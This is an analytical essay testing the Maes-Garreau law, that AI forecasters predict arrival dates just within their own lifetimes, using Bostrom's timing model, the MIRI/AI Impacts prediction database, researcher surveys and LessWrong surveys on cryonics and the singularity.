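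Many forecasters expect catastrophe rather than salvation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would almost certainly kill everyone, and they call for a global ban. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, worries in *Full speed ahead* about his chances of "surviving until age 65 rather than being killed before then" by AI.

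Such fears count against the claim that early dates come from a hope of rescue. Häggström takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence will arrive within seven years, and he dreads it. The fears are still compatible with the comparison with religion, since Jensen's followers also expected mass death, and Hughes counted excessive pessimism among the millennial tendencies. People can also both hope for superintelligence and fear it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a delay that he presumes would be very long. People who mainly wanted to save their own lives would be unlikely to propose a ban that might outlast them.

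### Wanting an early date and expecting one

Bostrom's paper asks when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. If it went well, they might keep the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old and live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once increases life expectancy when

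*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Waiting may be better still, because safety research can reduce the risk. But some people will die while they wait. In Bostrom's simplest model of this trade-off, the best time to launch, in years from now, is

*t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]*

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. A person's yearly risk of dying is *m* before a successful launch and *n* after it. If the expression in square brackets is below 1, the best time is now.

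Bostrom applies the formula to the average person, but the best launch date it gives depends heavily on how long someone can expect to live. If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, the best date is about thirteen years away for someone who can expect to live another 60 years, and about four months away for someone who can expect only 10 more. The old and the sick should therefore generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do.

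This calculation doesn't make superintelligence easier to build. In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that AGI will become possible in 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, then works out how long people should pause before using it. A dying person has the same reason to want a quick launch whether AGI is five or twenty years away.

People can also want an early date without expecting one. A New York Times profile of Kurzweil, quoted in *An appalling place* (2024), describes how he explained longevity escape velocity to his 98-year-old aunt. She replied, "Can you please hurry up with that?" and died two weeks later. She wanted it soon, but her reply doesn't show that she expected it in time. Häggström, by contrast, thinks superintelligence may come soon and objects to hurrying it.

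If wanting an early date leads people to expect one, Bostrom's argument implies that older forecasters would tend to give earlier dates than younger ones with the same evidence. But age is only a rough guide to what people want. Bostrom notes that a grandparent might prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and that others might want an early one for profit or glory. He also considers only the interests of people alive today, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he stresses that choosing the best timeline overall would mean weighing other factors too.

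### What forecasters leave unsaid

The forecasters who talk most about living forever are unlikely to be typical. In 2009 Kurzweil was giving about 60 talks a year, for as much as $30,000 each, and selling his own brand of longevity supplements. His hopes made him an attractive subject for a magazine profile. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, told Kushner he had "a wait-and-see reaction" to some of Kurzweil's ideas, and magazines are much less likely to profile someone for a view like that. Counting published hopes would therefore exaggerate how common they are among forecasters.

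Company leaders also have products to sell. Fortune (2026) described an essay by Amodei on the dangers of AI as a marketing message as well as an "impassioned prophecy", while accepting that he might be sincere. But commercial interests can also lead people to understate their hopes. In a 2024 essay, Amodei explained that Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI partly because it didn't want to sound like a propagandist. He added that talk of uploaded minds makes people take the subject less seriously. A researcher who privately hopes to live for centuries might keep quiet for the same reason. Bostrom also expects some people to adjust what they say they want to suit what others will approve of.

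Even a completely honest forecaster could not settle whether hope had changed a forecast. According to Kunda, people who reason towards a conclusion they want do not notice that they are doing so. Kurzweil could therefore sincerely deny that his father's death influenced his choice of 2029 and still be wrong. He could also be wrong if he said that it did, because he might have reached the same date anyway. He can explain how he got from the speed of microprocessors to 2029, but he cannot know what date he would have chosen if his father had lived.

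## Do predicted dates fall within the predictor's lifetime?

Whatever forecasters say about their hopes, anyone can compare the dates they published with the years in which they were likely to die. For each prediction, let

*D = predicted year − expected year of death*

Someone born in 1950 who lives to 80 will die in 2030, so a prediction of 2027 gives *D* = −3 and a prediction of 2060 gives *D* = 30. If the Maes-Garreau law holds in the form Maes reported, most values of *D* should lie just below zero.

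A second test is to plot the forecast horizon against the forecaster's age. The slope should be −1 under Maes's pattern and zero if age makes no difference. It doesn't depend on how long the forecasters are assumed to live, whereas raising the assumed lifespan from 80 to 90 lowers every *D* by ten years.

The slope is also harder to misread. If everyone, whatever their age, thought AI was 20 years away, 55-year-old forecasters with a life expectancy of 80 would all have *D* = −5, which could look like hope that AI will arrive just in time to save them. But 30-year-olds would have *D* = −30 and 75-year-olds *D* = 15, and the slope would be zero. A cluster just below zero is therefore weak evidence unless the forecasters' ages vary widely.

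### Maes's plot and Kelly's chart

Maes may have found a cluster of this kind. A 50-year-old who expects uploading in 20 years exactly matches her benchmark of age 70. She did not keep her data, so nobody can check whether her predictors were all about the same age.

She also looked only at people who had publicly predicted uploading, which could have produced a selection effect, since people may take more interest in uploading if they think it will come in time for them. Suppose that people of every age hold honest opinions spread evenly from 0 to 100 years, but only those who expect to live to see uploading make their predictions public. With a lifespan of 80, the 30-year-olds who do so will give horizons of up to 50 years, averaging 25, and the 70-year-olds will give horizons of up to 10 years, averaging 5. The average horizon then shrinks by half a year for each year of age, even though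 hope has not changed anyone's forecast.

Kelly tried to replace the lost data. With a researcher's help, he gathered all the predictions of the singularity he could find and charted them against the predictors' birthdates. He reports that in half the predictions, the singularity was due before the predictor's death, assuming a lifespan of 100. He thought this supported Maes and Garreau, but he defined his own law as "most" predictions falling within the predictor's lifetime, and he found only half, even with such a generous lifespan. He also doesn't say how many of the dates came shortly before death.

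The chart gives a single year for each person, which misrepresents some of them. For example, it lists Minsky at 2070, but he also gave a range of 5 to 500 years.

### The 2012 database

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled a much larger collection for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala used them to test the Maes-Garreau law.

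They could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years either side of the predictor's expected death. Under the heading "Nerds Don't Get Raptured", they concluded that the evidence did not support the law.

Sotala had already posted a more detailed count in the comments on an earlier article by Armstrong, *AI timeline predictions* (2012). He assumed that everyone would live to 80, or to their current age if they were already older. Of 65 predictions, 31 put AI within the predictor's lifetime. Some people had made several predictions, so Sotala also counted only the earliest from each person, and 19 of those 46 fell within the predictor's lifetime.

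He then listed *D* for 37 predictions, again without repeats:

| Predicted date | Predictions |
|---|---|
| More than 20 years before expected death | 6 |
| 11 to 20 years before | 3 |
| 0 to 10 years before | 9 |
| 1 to 10 years after | 5 |
| 11 to 20 years after | 4 |
| More than 20 years after | 10 |

The nine predicted dates that fall in the last ten years of the predictor's life look like a small cluster. If the 25 dates within thirty years of the predictor's death were spread evenly, four or five would fall in those ten years, and nine or more would fall there by chance about once in forty tries.

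However, the cluster depends on where one period ends and the next begins. Two of the nine dates fall in the expected year of death. If that year counts as the start of the next period, the ten years before it contain seven dates, and so do the ten years that begin with it. Chance would put seven or more dates in the earlier period about one time in ten. Only one of the 37 dates falls in the last five years before the expected year of death, so there is little sign of people expecting rescue "in the nick of time".

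A better comparison than an even spread would pair the predictors' ages and horizons at random many times, because forecasters tend to be middle-aged and to favour certain horizons. Random pairing keeps both tendencies but breaks any link between them. One of Armstrong's readers suggested this and asked what share of the random pairs would put AI within the predictor's lifetime. The reply was that the real share looked roughly the same. That comparison covered arrival at any point in a lifetime, so it doesn't directly test whether predictions cluster near the end.

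AI Impacts later cleaned up the database, removing duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that didn't seem to be about general AI, and adding some missing predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted years until AI in the resulting set of 65 predictions. A correlation of −1 would mean that the predicted years fell in a perfect straight line as age rose, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship.

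### The choice of lifespan

Maes used an age of 70, Sotala used 80 and Kelly used 100. Applying each of these to Sotala's 37 predictions, and ignoring his adjustment for the very old, gives quite different results:

| Assumed lifespan | Dates within lifetime | Dates in the last ten years of life |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (Maes) | 11 (30%) | 5 |
| 80 (Sotala) | 18 (49%) | 9 |
| 100 (Kelly) | 27 (73%) | 4 |

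Kelly's law says that most predictions fall within the predictor's lifetime. This is true of these forecasters if they live to 100, but not if they live to 80. The small cluster of predicted dates before the predictor's death appears only with an assumed lifespan of 80.

If hope affects forecasts, the relevant lifespan is the one the forecaster expects, which none of these analyses measured. People who hope for radical life extension may expect to live well past 80. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so if he lives to 80, his predicted dates for AGI (2029) and the singularity (2045) fall one year and seventeen years after his death. If he lives to 100, they fall nineteen years and three years before it. A critic could therefore make him fit the law closely by assuming a lifespan of 100 and using his date for the singularity.

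### How large an effect could go unnoticed

A correlation of almost zero sounds decisive, but the correlation depends on how widely the forecasts vary as well as on the slope. The two are related by

*slope = correlation × (spread of horizons ÷ spread of ages)*

where "spread" means the standard deviation. Sotala's 37 values of *D* have a standard deviation of about 44 years. It is therefore reasonable to assume, for illustration, that horizons have a standard deviation of 40 years and ages one of 15. AI Impacts' result then implies

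*slope = −0.017 × (40 ÷ 15) ≈ −0.05*

On this estimate, each extra year of age brings the predicted date closer by only two or three weeks, but the estimate is very uncertain. With 65 predictions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.26 to 0.23, which corresponds to a slope between about −0.7 and 0.6. This range excludes the slope of −1 that the law requires, but includes a slope of −0.5, at which a 70-year-old's horizon would be 20 years shorter than a 30-year-old's. The range is wider if AI Impacts lacked ages for some of the 65 predictors.

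A few very distant dates cause much of this uncertainty. One prediction in Sotala's list falls 184 years after the predictor's expected death and accounts for about 40% of the list's variance. In the cleaned dataset, a handful of extreme predictions also push the mean date to 2067, compared with a median of 2037. These dates are AI Impacts' measure of when each person thought AI would become more likely than not.

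Armstrong and Sotala's count of 12 in 55 is also less conclusive than it looks, because they didn't estimate how many predictions chance would put within five years of death. If chance would put 15% of them there, about 8 of the 55 would qualify with no bias at all. Now let one forecaster in ten choose a date just before their own death. The expected total becomes

*0.9 × 8.25 + 5.5 ≈ 13*

which is very close to the 12 they found. But chance alone would also produce 12 or more about one time in nine. The count is therefore strong evidence that most forecasters don't behave as Maes described, and says little about whether a tenth of them do.

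Armstrong's method of turning statements into dates adds more noise. When a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong used its midpoint, and he had to judge whether a phrase such as "within thirty years" was a range or an end date. If he treated such phrases as ranges, a 40-year-old who said "within eighty years" would be recorded as predicting AI in 40 years, when the forecaster would be 80. That would fit the law perfectly, although the forecaster had named only an outer limit. AI Impacts notes that this method could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, even if the two speakers meant much the same thing.

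AI Impacts acknowledges that another effect might be hiding the law. Older researchers had lived through the disappointments of the 1970s and 1980s, which may have made them more cautious. If hope made their dates ten years earlier and caution made them ten years later, the slope would be zero even though hope had a substantial effect. A researcher could separate the two effects by comparing older people who had worked on AI during those decades with people of the same age who had not, but the database is too small for that.

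### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a different pattern, the one in the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions they examined, 34 (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. In his earlier article, Armstrong had left out predictions of more than 75 years and found that half of the rest fell between 15 and 30 years away.

This would explain the one hint of the law that Armstrong noticed in Sotala's plot, which was that 50-year-olds seemed slightly more likely than others to predict AI just within their lifetimes. A 50-year-old who gives a common horizon of 25 years will name a date five years before they turn 80, even without thinking about death.

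The usual explanation for the pattern is that twenty years is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their career. The point about careers fits young forecasters poorly. A 30-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years will be 50 when the date arrives, with much of a career still ahead. If forecasters were protecting their careers, the young would choose longer horizons than the old, and the slope of horizon against age would again be negative.

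Forecasters may choose twenty years because it is a convenient round number for "eventually, but not soon". A hope of seeing AI could also contribute, if it makes people of every age want an early date.

The preference for a fixed horizon also seems to have lasted for decades. AI Impacts found that predictions made before 2000 and those made later had similar horizons, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and its horizon. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so a large difference would be surprising. However, all six predictions from before 1980 had horizons below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

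### The mislabelled experts

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet. The column they read as marking experts seems to have recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, and one entry was "expert authority". That entry covered both experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. An AI researcher who gave an argument or a model was counted as a non-expert.

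Grace found that 62 predictions had the label, the same as the number of supposed experts in the paper. Kurzweil, Moravec, Brooks and two others appeared in both groups, so the paper partly compared people with themselves. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

The error does not affect the lifespan test, which used only the predictor's age, the year of the prediction and the predicted date. It doesn't affect the total of 34 predictions at 16 to 25 years either, because that total combines the two groups. It does remove the evidence that experts and non-experts share the pattern. Armstrong therefore compared the predictions again, using AI Impacts' grouping of people by their work:

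| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong thought that every group except the last still favoured horizons of 10 to 25 years, but he called the data "incredibly sparse". The preference is not obvious among the other AI researchers, since almost as many of them gave horizons of more than 75 years. The groups now look quite different, and AGI researchers resemble futurists more than they resemble other AI researchers.

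Among predictions made since 2000, the median date from AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. A hope unrelated to age might cause such a gap. But AI Impacts thinks that optimists being more likely to go into AGI research could account for a difference of up to about two decades, enough to explain the whole gap.

### Uploading and the singularity

Even if these results are correct, the law could still hold for technologies that would save the forecaster's life. AI Impacts considers it plausible that the law holds for uploading or the singularity but not for human-level AI, which is the subject of the 2012 database.

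The database includes people with no apparent stake in the date. Its first entry is Alan Turing's 1950 prediction of how well computers would do in a test of conversation by 2000. Forecasters like him would dilute any effect of hope. If one forecaster in five were counting on AI for rescue and followed the law exactly, while the rest ignored their own ages, the overall slope would be about −0.2. With the spreads assumed earlier, the correlation would be about −0.08, far too small to detect in 65 predictions.

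But people who expect advanced AI to lead quickly to uploading, as Maes's colleagues did, should show the pattern in their AI forecasts too. Kelly's chart was about the singularity itself, and even there only half the dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming a lifespan of 100 years.

A 2011 survey of readers of LessWrong, an online forum where interest in the singularity is unusually strong, also suggests that respondents did not generally expect it within a normal lifespan. The median respondent was 25 years old, and the median predicted date was 2080. American life tables gave a 25-year-old about 52 more years, so a typical reader could expect to die around 2063, about 17 years before that date. The two medians don't show how each person's prediction compared with their own age. A quarter of respondents gave 2050 or earlier, which most of them could expect to live to see. Some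 respondents may also have been counting on medical progress to keep them alive until 2080.

Maes's graph, now lost, is therefore the only direct evidence that the law holds for uploading. A new test would need the birth year of everyone who has published a predicted date for uploading and, ideally, how long each of them expected to live when they made the prediction.

### Newer evidence

A 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers offers a partial check on more recent forecasts. It included a question about how long respondents had worked in their main area of research, but none about their age. Experience barely correlated with their dates for HLMI, and more experienced researchers gave slightly later dates, whereas the law predicts earlier ones. Years of experience are an imperfect substitute for age, since a 50-year-old may have entered the field recently, but a strong tendency to expect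 AI at the end of one's life should still have been visible.

The survey also counts against the idea that the horizon never changes. In a similar survey in 2016, researchers' combined forecast for HLMI was 2061, 45 years away. If the horizon had stayed at 45 years, the 2022 forecast would have been 2067, but it was 2059.

Some groups now predict AGI so soon that comparing the dates with the forecasters' lifespans reveals little. 80,000 Hours reports that leaders of AI companies have predicted AGI within two to five years. Nearly everyone who expects AGI in five years will also expect to live to see it, whatever they hope for. Assuming a lifespan of 80, only forecasters in their seventies would be predicting a date close to their own death. A young researcher who predicts AGI in five years might still be predicting it too early because they want it, even though a much later date would also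 fall within their lifetime.

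## Surveys comparing hopes, fears and expected dates

Researchers can use surveys to detect an effect of hope that is independent of the forecaster's age. Several surveys have included questions about both what people expect from advanced AI and when they expect it, but few researchers have compared the answers.

### Optimism among AI researchers

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues did compare them in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). In 2019, they contacted 2,652 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 responded. They asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is easier to achieve than the usual version of HLMI, because the machines don't have to be cheaper than people or able to do everything. The respondents' combined forecast gave it a 50% chance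 of happening by 2060.

The respondents also assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median researcher gave 20% to extremely good outcomes, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and 2% to extremely bad ones, such as extinction. Zhang and colleagues scored the outcomes from 2 (extremely good) to −2 (extremely bad) and calculated each person's average, weighted by the probabilities they gave. The typical score was 0.59, between "more or less neutral" (0) and "on balance good" (1).

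They then tested whether these scores predicted the dates of 289 respondents, allowing for differences such as gender, region, workplace and the wording of the question. Their model works with the logarithm of the forecast horizon, so a coefficient of *b* multiplies the horizon by *eᵇ*. The coefficient for optimism was −0.028, with a standard error of 0.123:

*e^(−0.028) ≈ 0.97*

Someone who scored one point higher gave a horizon about 3% shorter, or roughly one year of the 41 between 2019 and 2060. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% shorter to 24% longer, or ten years in either direction. The result does not support the idea that hopeful researchers expect AI much sooner, but a five-year effect could easily have gone undetected.

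Years since a respondent's first degree, a rough proxy for age, did not significantly predict dates either. The estimate was for slightly earlier dates among older researchers, as Maes's observation would suggest, but chance could easily explain the difference.

The scores also measure respondents' hopes for humanity rather than for themselves. If one respondent in twenty hoped for personal transcendence and gave a much earlier date because of it, an average over all 289 would barely change.

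A larger survey could give a more precise answer. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. The response rate was 15%. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

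Almost half of these optimists (48%) gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Dividing researchers into the hopeful and the fearful would therefore misclassify many who are both.

Grace and colleagues do not report whether the optimists gave earlier dates, but they have published the anonymised answers, so others can check. About 1,700 people gave usable dates for HLMI, enough for even a correlation of 0.05 to be statistically significant.

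Respondents to the same survey also chose the rate of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Faster progress was the choice of 39%, slower progress of 35%, and the current speed of 27%. These answers may be a better measure of whether people want AI soon than the outcomes they predict, because someone can expect HLMI to be wonderful and still be in no hurry for it.

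Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others and were also more hopeful, which fits the idea that hope makes dates earlier. Their median probability for an extremely good outcome was 15%, compared with 10% among those who had studied in North America. But they also gave a higher median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment when Grace and colleagues asked about it directly, at 10% compared with 5%. The groups may also have differed in their training, their employers or what they had read about AI.

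### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about "full automation of labor" instead of HLMI. They defined this as the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, whereas HLMI refers to every *task*. Respondents gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than HLMI.

The two dates should be close together, because a machine that can do every task in a job should be able to do the job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. Respondents asked about full automation had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named another they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of obstacles. Only respondents asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

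Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. They gave the other half three time spans and asked for the chance of HLMI within each. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away.

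Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their coefficient of −0.570 for the form of the question corresponds to a horizon about 43% shorter, although they describe it as 57%. They caution that none of their significant results would remain significant after correction for the number of factors they tested, but the larger survey makes the result on question form more credible.

In Zhang's data, one extra point of optimism could plausibly shorten a 41-year horizon by ten years at most. Asking about occupations instead of tasks shifts the date by almost seven times as much. Comparing a hopeful group's date for "AGI" with a sceptical group's date for "full automation" would therefore provide very little evidence about how hope affects forecasts.

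These wording effects suggest that people aren't firmly committed to their dates. If mentioning surgeons and truck drivers can move a forecast by decades, a strong wish to survive might move it too. The effects don't create a false link between hope and dates among people who answer the same question, because the researchers assigned the wording at random.

The two questions can also test Kunda's point that wishes have more influence when terms are vague. HLMI is defined in terms of "every task", which is more abstract than a list of jobs, so if Kunda is right, optimism should predict HLMI dates more strongly than full-automation dates.

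### Who answers

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups the same questions in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Replies | Median date for a 50% chance | Average chance of a good outcome | Average chance of an extremely bad outcome |
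|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 41% | 18% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 53% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 61% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 60% | 8% |

People at the AGI conferences gave a median date ten years earlier than the most-cited authors did, but they were less confident that AI would be good for humanity and put the probability of an existential catastrophe three times as high. However, the two groups' mean dates were almost the same, 2073 and 2072, because a few respondents gave very distant years.

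Müller and Bostrom also asked which kinds of research would contribute most to HLMI. In the AGI group, 46% chose whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain that mind uploading would need. None of the most-cited authors chose it. Yet Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. This is only modest evidence against a link between hopes of uploading and early dates, because someone can think brain emulation is useful for research without hoping to live in a computer.

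The conferences drew people whose views already differed. A researcher who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to travel to a conference about it, and may not answer a survey about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told the organisers he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses. Two were from the group of most-cited authors, and both gave earlier dates than that group's median, but three responses are too few to show what the other non-respondents thought.

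Selection can also hide an effect of hope. Suppose 400 researchers fall into four groups of 100, depending on whether they long for AI to save them and whether they expect it soon. The two traits are unrelated, but only researchers with at least one of them attend an AGI conference. Of the 200 attendees who long for AI to save them, half expect it soon. The other 100 attendees all expect it soon, because they would not have attended otherwise. A survey at this conference would make it look as if hope leads people to expect AI later.

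It is unclear whether people who think a lot about advanced AI are more hopeful than others, because two of Grace and colleagues' tables conflict. In one, only 41% of those who had thought a lot about the technology's social impact gave extremely good outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 68% of those who had thought little about it. In the other, the median chance given to extremely good outcomes was 15% among those who had thought more and 10% among the others. If only 41% of a group gave more than 10%, its median cannot be 15%, so at least one table must be wrong or describe a different group.

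### Experts, superforecasters and the public

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. It also asked what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. The panel included superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records. The institute put the same questions to members of the public.

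| Group | Expect a positive effect | Median date for eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 69.8% | 2028 |
| AI experts | 57.5% | 2030 |
| Public | 42.0% | 2037 |

The more positive a group was, the earlier the date it expected. This is the order we would see if hope made forecasts earlier, but with only three groups, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six.

Knowledge could produce the same order. Someone who has watched AI systems improve quickly has reason to expect the next milestone soon. They may also have seen more of what the systems are good for and so expect more benefit from them. The public's answers look more like unfamiliarity with the subject than a lack of hope. All three groups roughly agreed about the near future, with medians of 3 to 3.5 hours for the longest tasks that AI would manage by the end of 2026. But the public then expected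 the increase from 3 hours to 8 to take about another ten years:

*8 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7, or about 1.4 doublings*

*10 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 7 years per doubling*

The record doubled during the survey, from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April to 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, when the testing group METR published a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. People who followed such results had good reason to expect progress much faster than one doubling every seven years. The calculation is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

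The superforecasters' date, the earliest given, is particularly hard to explain by hope. They were chosen for the panel because they had forecast other subjects accurately, and they have no obvious reason to long for AI to save them more than AI experts do. The experts were not hopeful about everything either. Although 72.7% of them thought AI would make people better at solving problems, 68.4% thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, almost the same share as among the public.

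Hope of personal transcendence should influence forecasts of when AI will be able to finish a day's programming less than forecasts of AGI or uploading, because an AI that can do this does not save anybody from death. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the superforecasters' median date for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. This three-year gap is small compared with the experts' uncertainty. They gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

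### Early dates and fear

Surveys suggest that many other people share Häggström's dread of AI that may come soon.

The AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress during 2025. According to the research group Epoch AI, the 421 respondents came mainly through posts on X and the AI Digest newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually no more than five years. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% by 2040, but three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

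These respondents expected HLMI much sooner than the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey, whose date was 2047. They were also more fearful, since only 38% of the researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. News about AI may explain part of the gap in dates, because the AI Digest survey came more than a year later. Its respondents also followed a newsletter about AI, and may have done so because they already expected rapid and dangerous progress.

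The AI Digest survey also asked for forecasts that could be checked within a year:

| Question | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
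| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Fear does not seem to have made these people exaggerate AI progress in general. Their median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on two of them. It was little more than half the true figure for revenue, but clearly too high for public concern. The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

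Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores but was about as accurate. Its accuracy score on the benchmark questions averaged −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the second group. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups did not really differ in accuracy, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 39% of the time.

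People who gave early dates therefore showed no clear sign of poorer judgement about the coming year. But this is a weak test of their dates for HLMI, because a respondent could predict benchmark scores well twelve months ahead and still let hope or fear determine how much a high score matters.

Another survey, in February 2026, polled people invited to a summit on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent loss of control. The 59 leaders and thinkers who let the organisers share their answers gave a median date of 2033 for AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%.

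Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to see more danger. The correlation between date and risk was −0.25 (n = 59, 95% confidence interval about −0.48 to 0.01). This link need not come from fear, because people would have less time to learn how to control AGI if it arrived sooner. Selection may also help explain why this group's dates are so early.

Many of these people may also hope for a much longer life. But early dates are common among people with a great deal to fear, so an early date is poor evidence that someone expects AI to save them.

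### Cryonics and the singularity

LessWrong's community surveys are the best place to look for a direct test, because they asked about both survival and the singularity. In the 2009 survey, 166 people estimated the chances that cryonics would work and that anti-ageing drugs would let someone alive at the time live past 1,000. They also estimated the year of the singularity, with a median of 2067.

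The organiser, who wrote under the name Yvain, tried correlating every answer with every other. Yvain's *survey results* (2009) show that belief in cryonics correlates with belief in anti-ageing drugs, but none of the significant correlations listed involves the date of the singularity. One person gave the year 100,000, which weakens this evidence against a link. An ordinary correlation gives enormous weight to such an extreme answer, so it could have hidden a link among everyone else.

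Of the 1,090 respondents to the 2011 survey, 47 had signed up for cryonics, 583 were considering it and 388 had rejected it. Older people were less likely to believe transhumanist claims, although they had less time to wait for the technology.

Later surveys found a similar age difference. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey* reports that in 2014, respondents older than 26 gave cryonics a median 7% chance of working, while younger ones gave it 12%. The foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* reports that the age pattern for interest in cryonics was consistent with earlier data. If people grew more confident of rescue as their need for it grew, older respondents should have been more confident than younger ones. But the age groups may differ for other reasons, and almost everyone in these surveys was too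 young to be facing death soon.

Some people also evidently wanted cryonics enough to sign up without believing it was likely to work. In the 2013 survey, experienced members of the community gave it an average 15% chance of working, and newcomers gave it 21%. Yet 13% of the experienced members had signed up, and none of the newcomers had.

Nobody appears to have published the most relevant comparison, between how much LessWrong members want to escape death and when they expect the singularity. Yvain released the 2011 survey answers, except those of 160 people who wanted privacy, so much of the work would be straightforward. An analyst could compare the singularity dates given by people who had signed up for cryonics, were considering it or had rejected it, controlling for age and time in the community. Ranking the dates, or taking the logarithm of the number of years until each one, would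 keep a few extreme answers from dominating the result.

The middle half of the 2011 respondents gave dates between 2050 and 2150, a spread wide enough to make small effects hard to detect. If nearly everyone in the released data gave a usable date, comparing those considering cryonics with those who had rejected it would have a good chance of detecting a 12-year difference from the median horizon of 69 years. So few people had signed up that comparing them with those who had rejected it would reliably detect only a difference of about 25 years. Pooling later surveys that asked the same questions would help detect smaller differences. *2022 Survey Results* lists 1,636 respondents for 2013 and 3,083 for 2016.

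An analyst would also have to decide what counts as hope. Respondents' estimates of the chance that someone now alive will reach the age of 1,000 are a poor measure, because anyone who expects an early singularity may reasonably expect it to cure ageing. Signing up for cryonics shows a wish to survive, but people also use it as a fallback, as Kurzweil does. A better survey would ask people how long they want to live and how much they would mind dying before advanced AI arrives, separately from what they think is possible.

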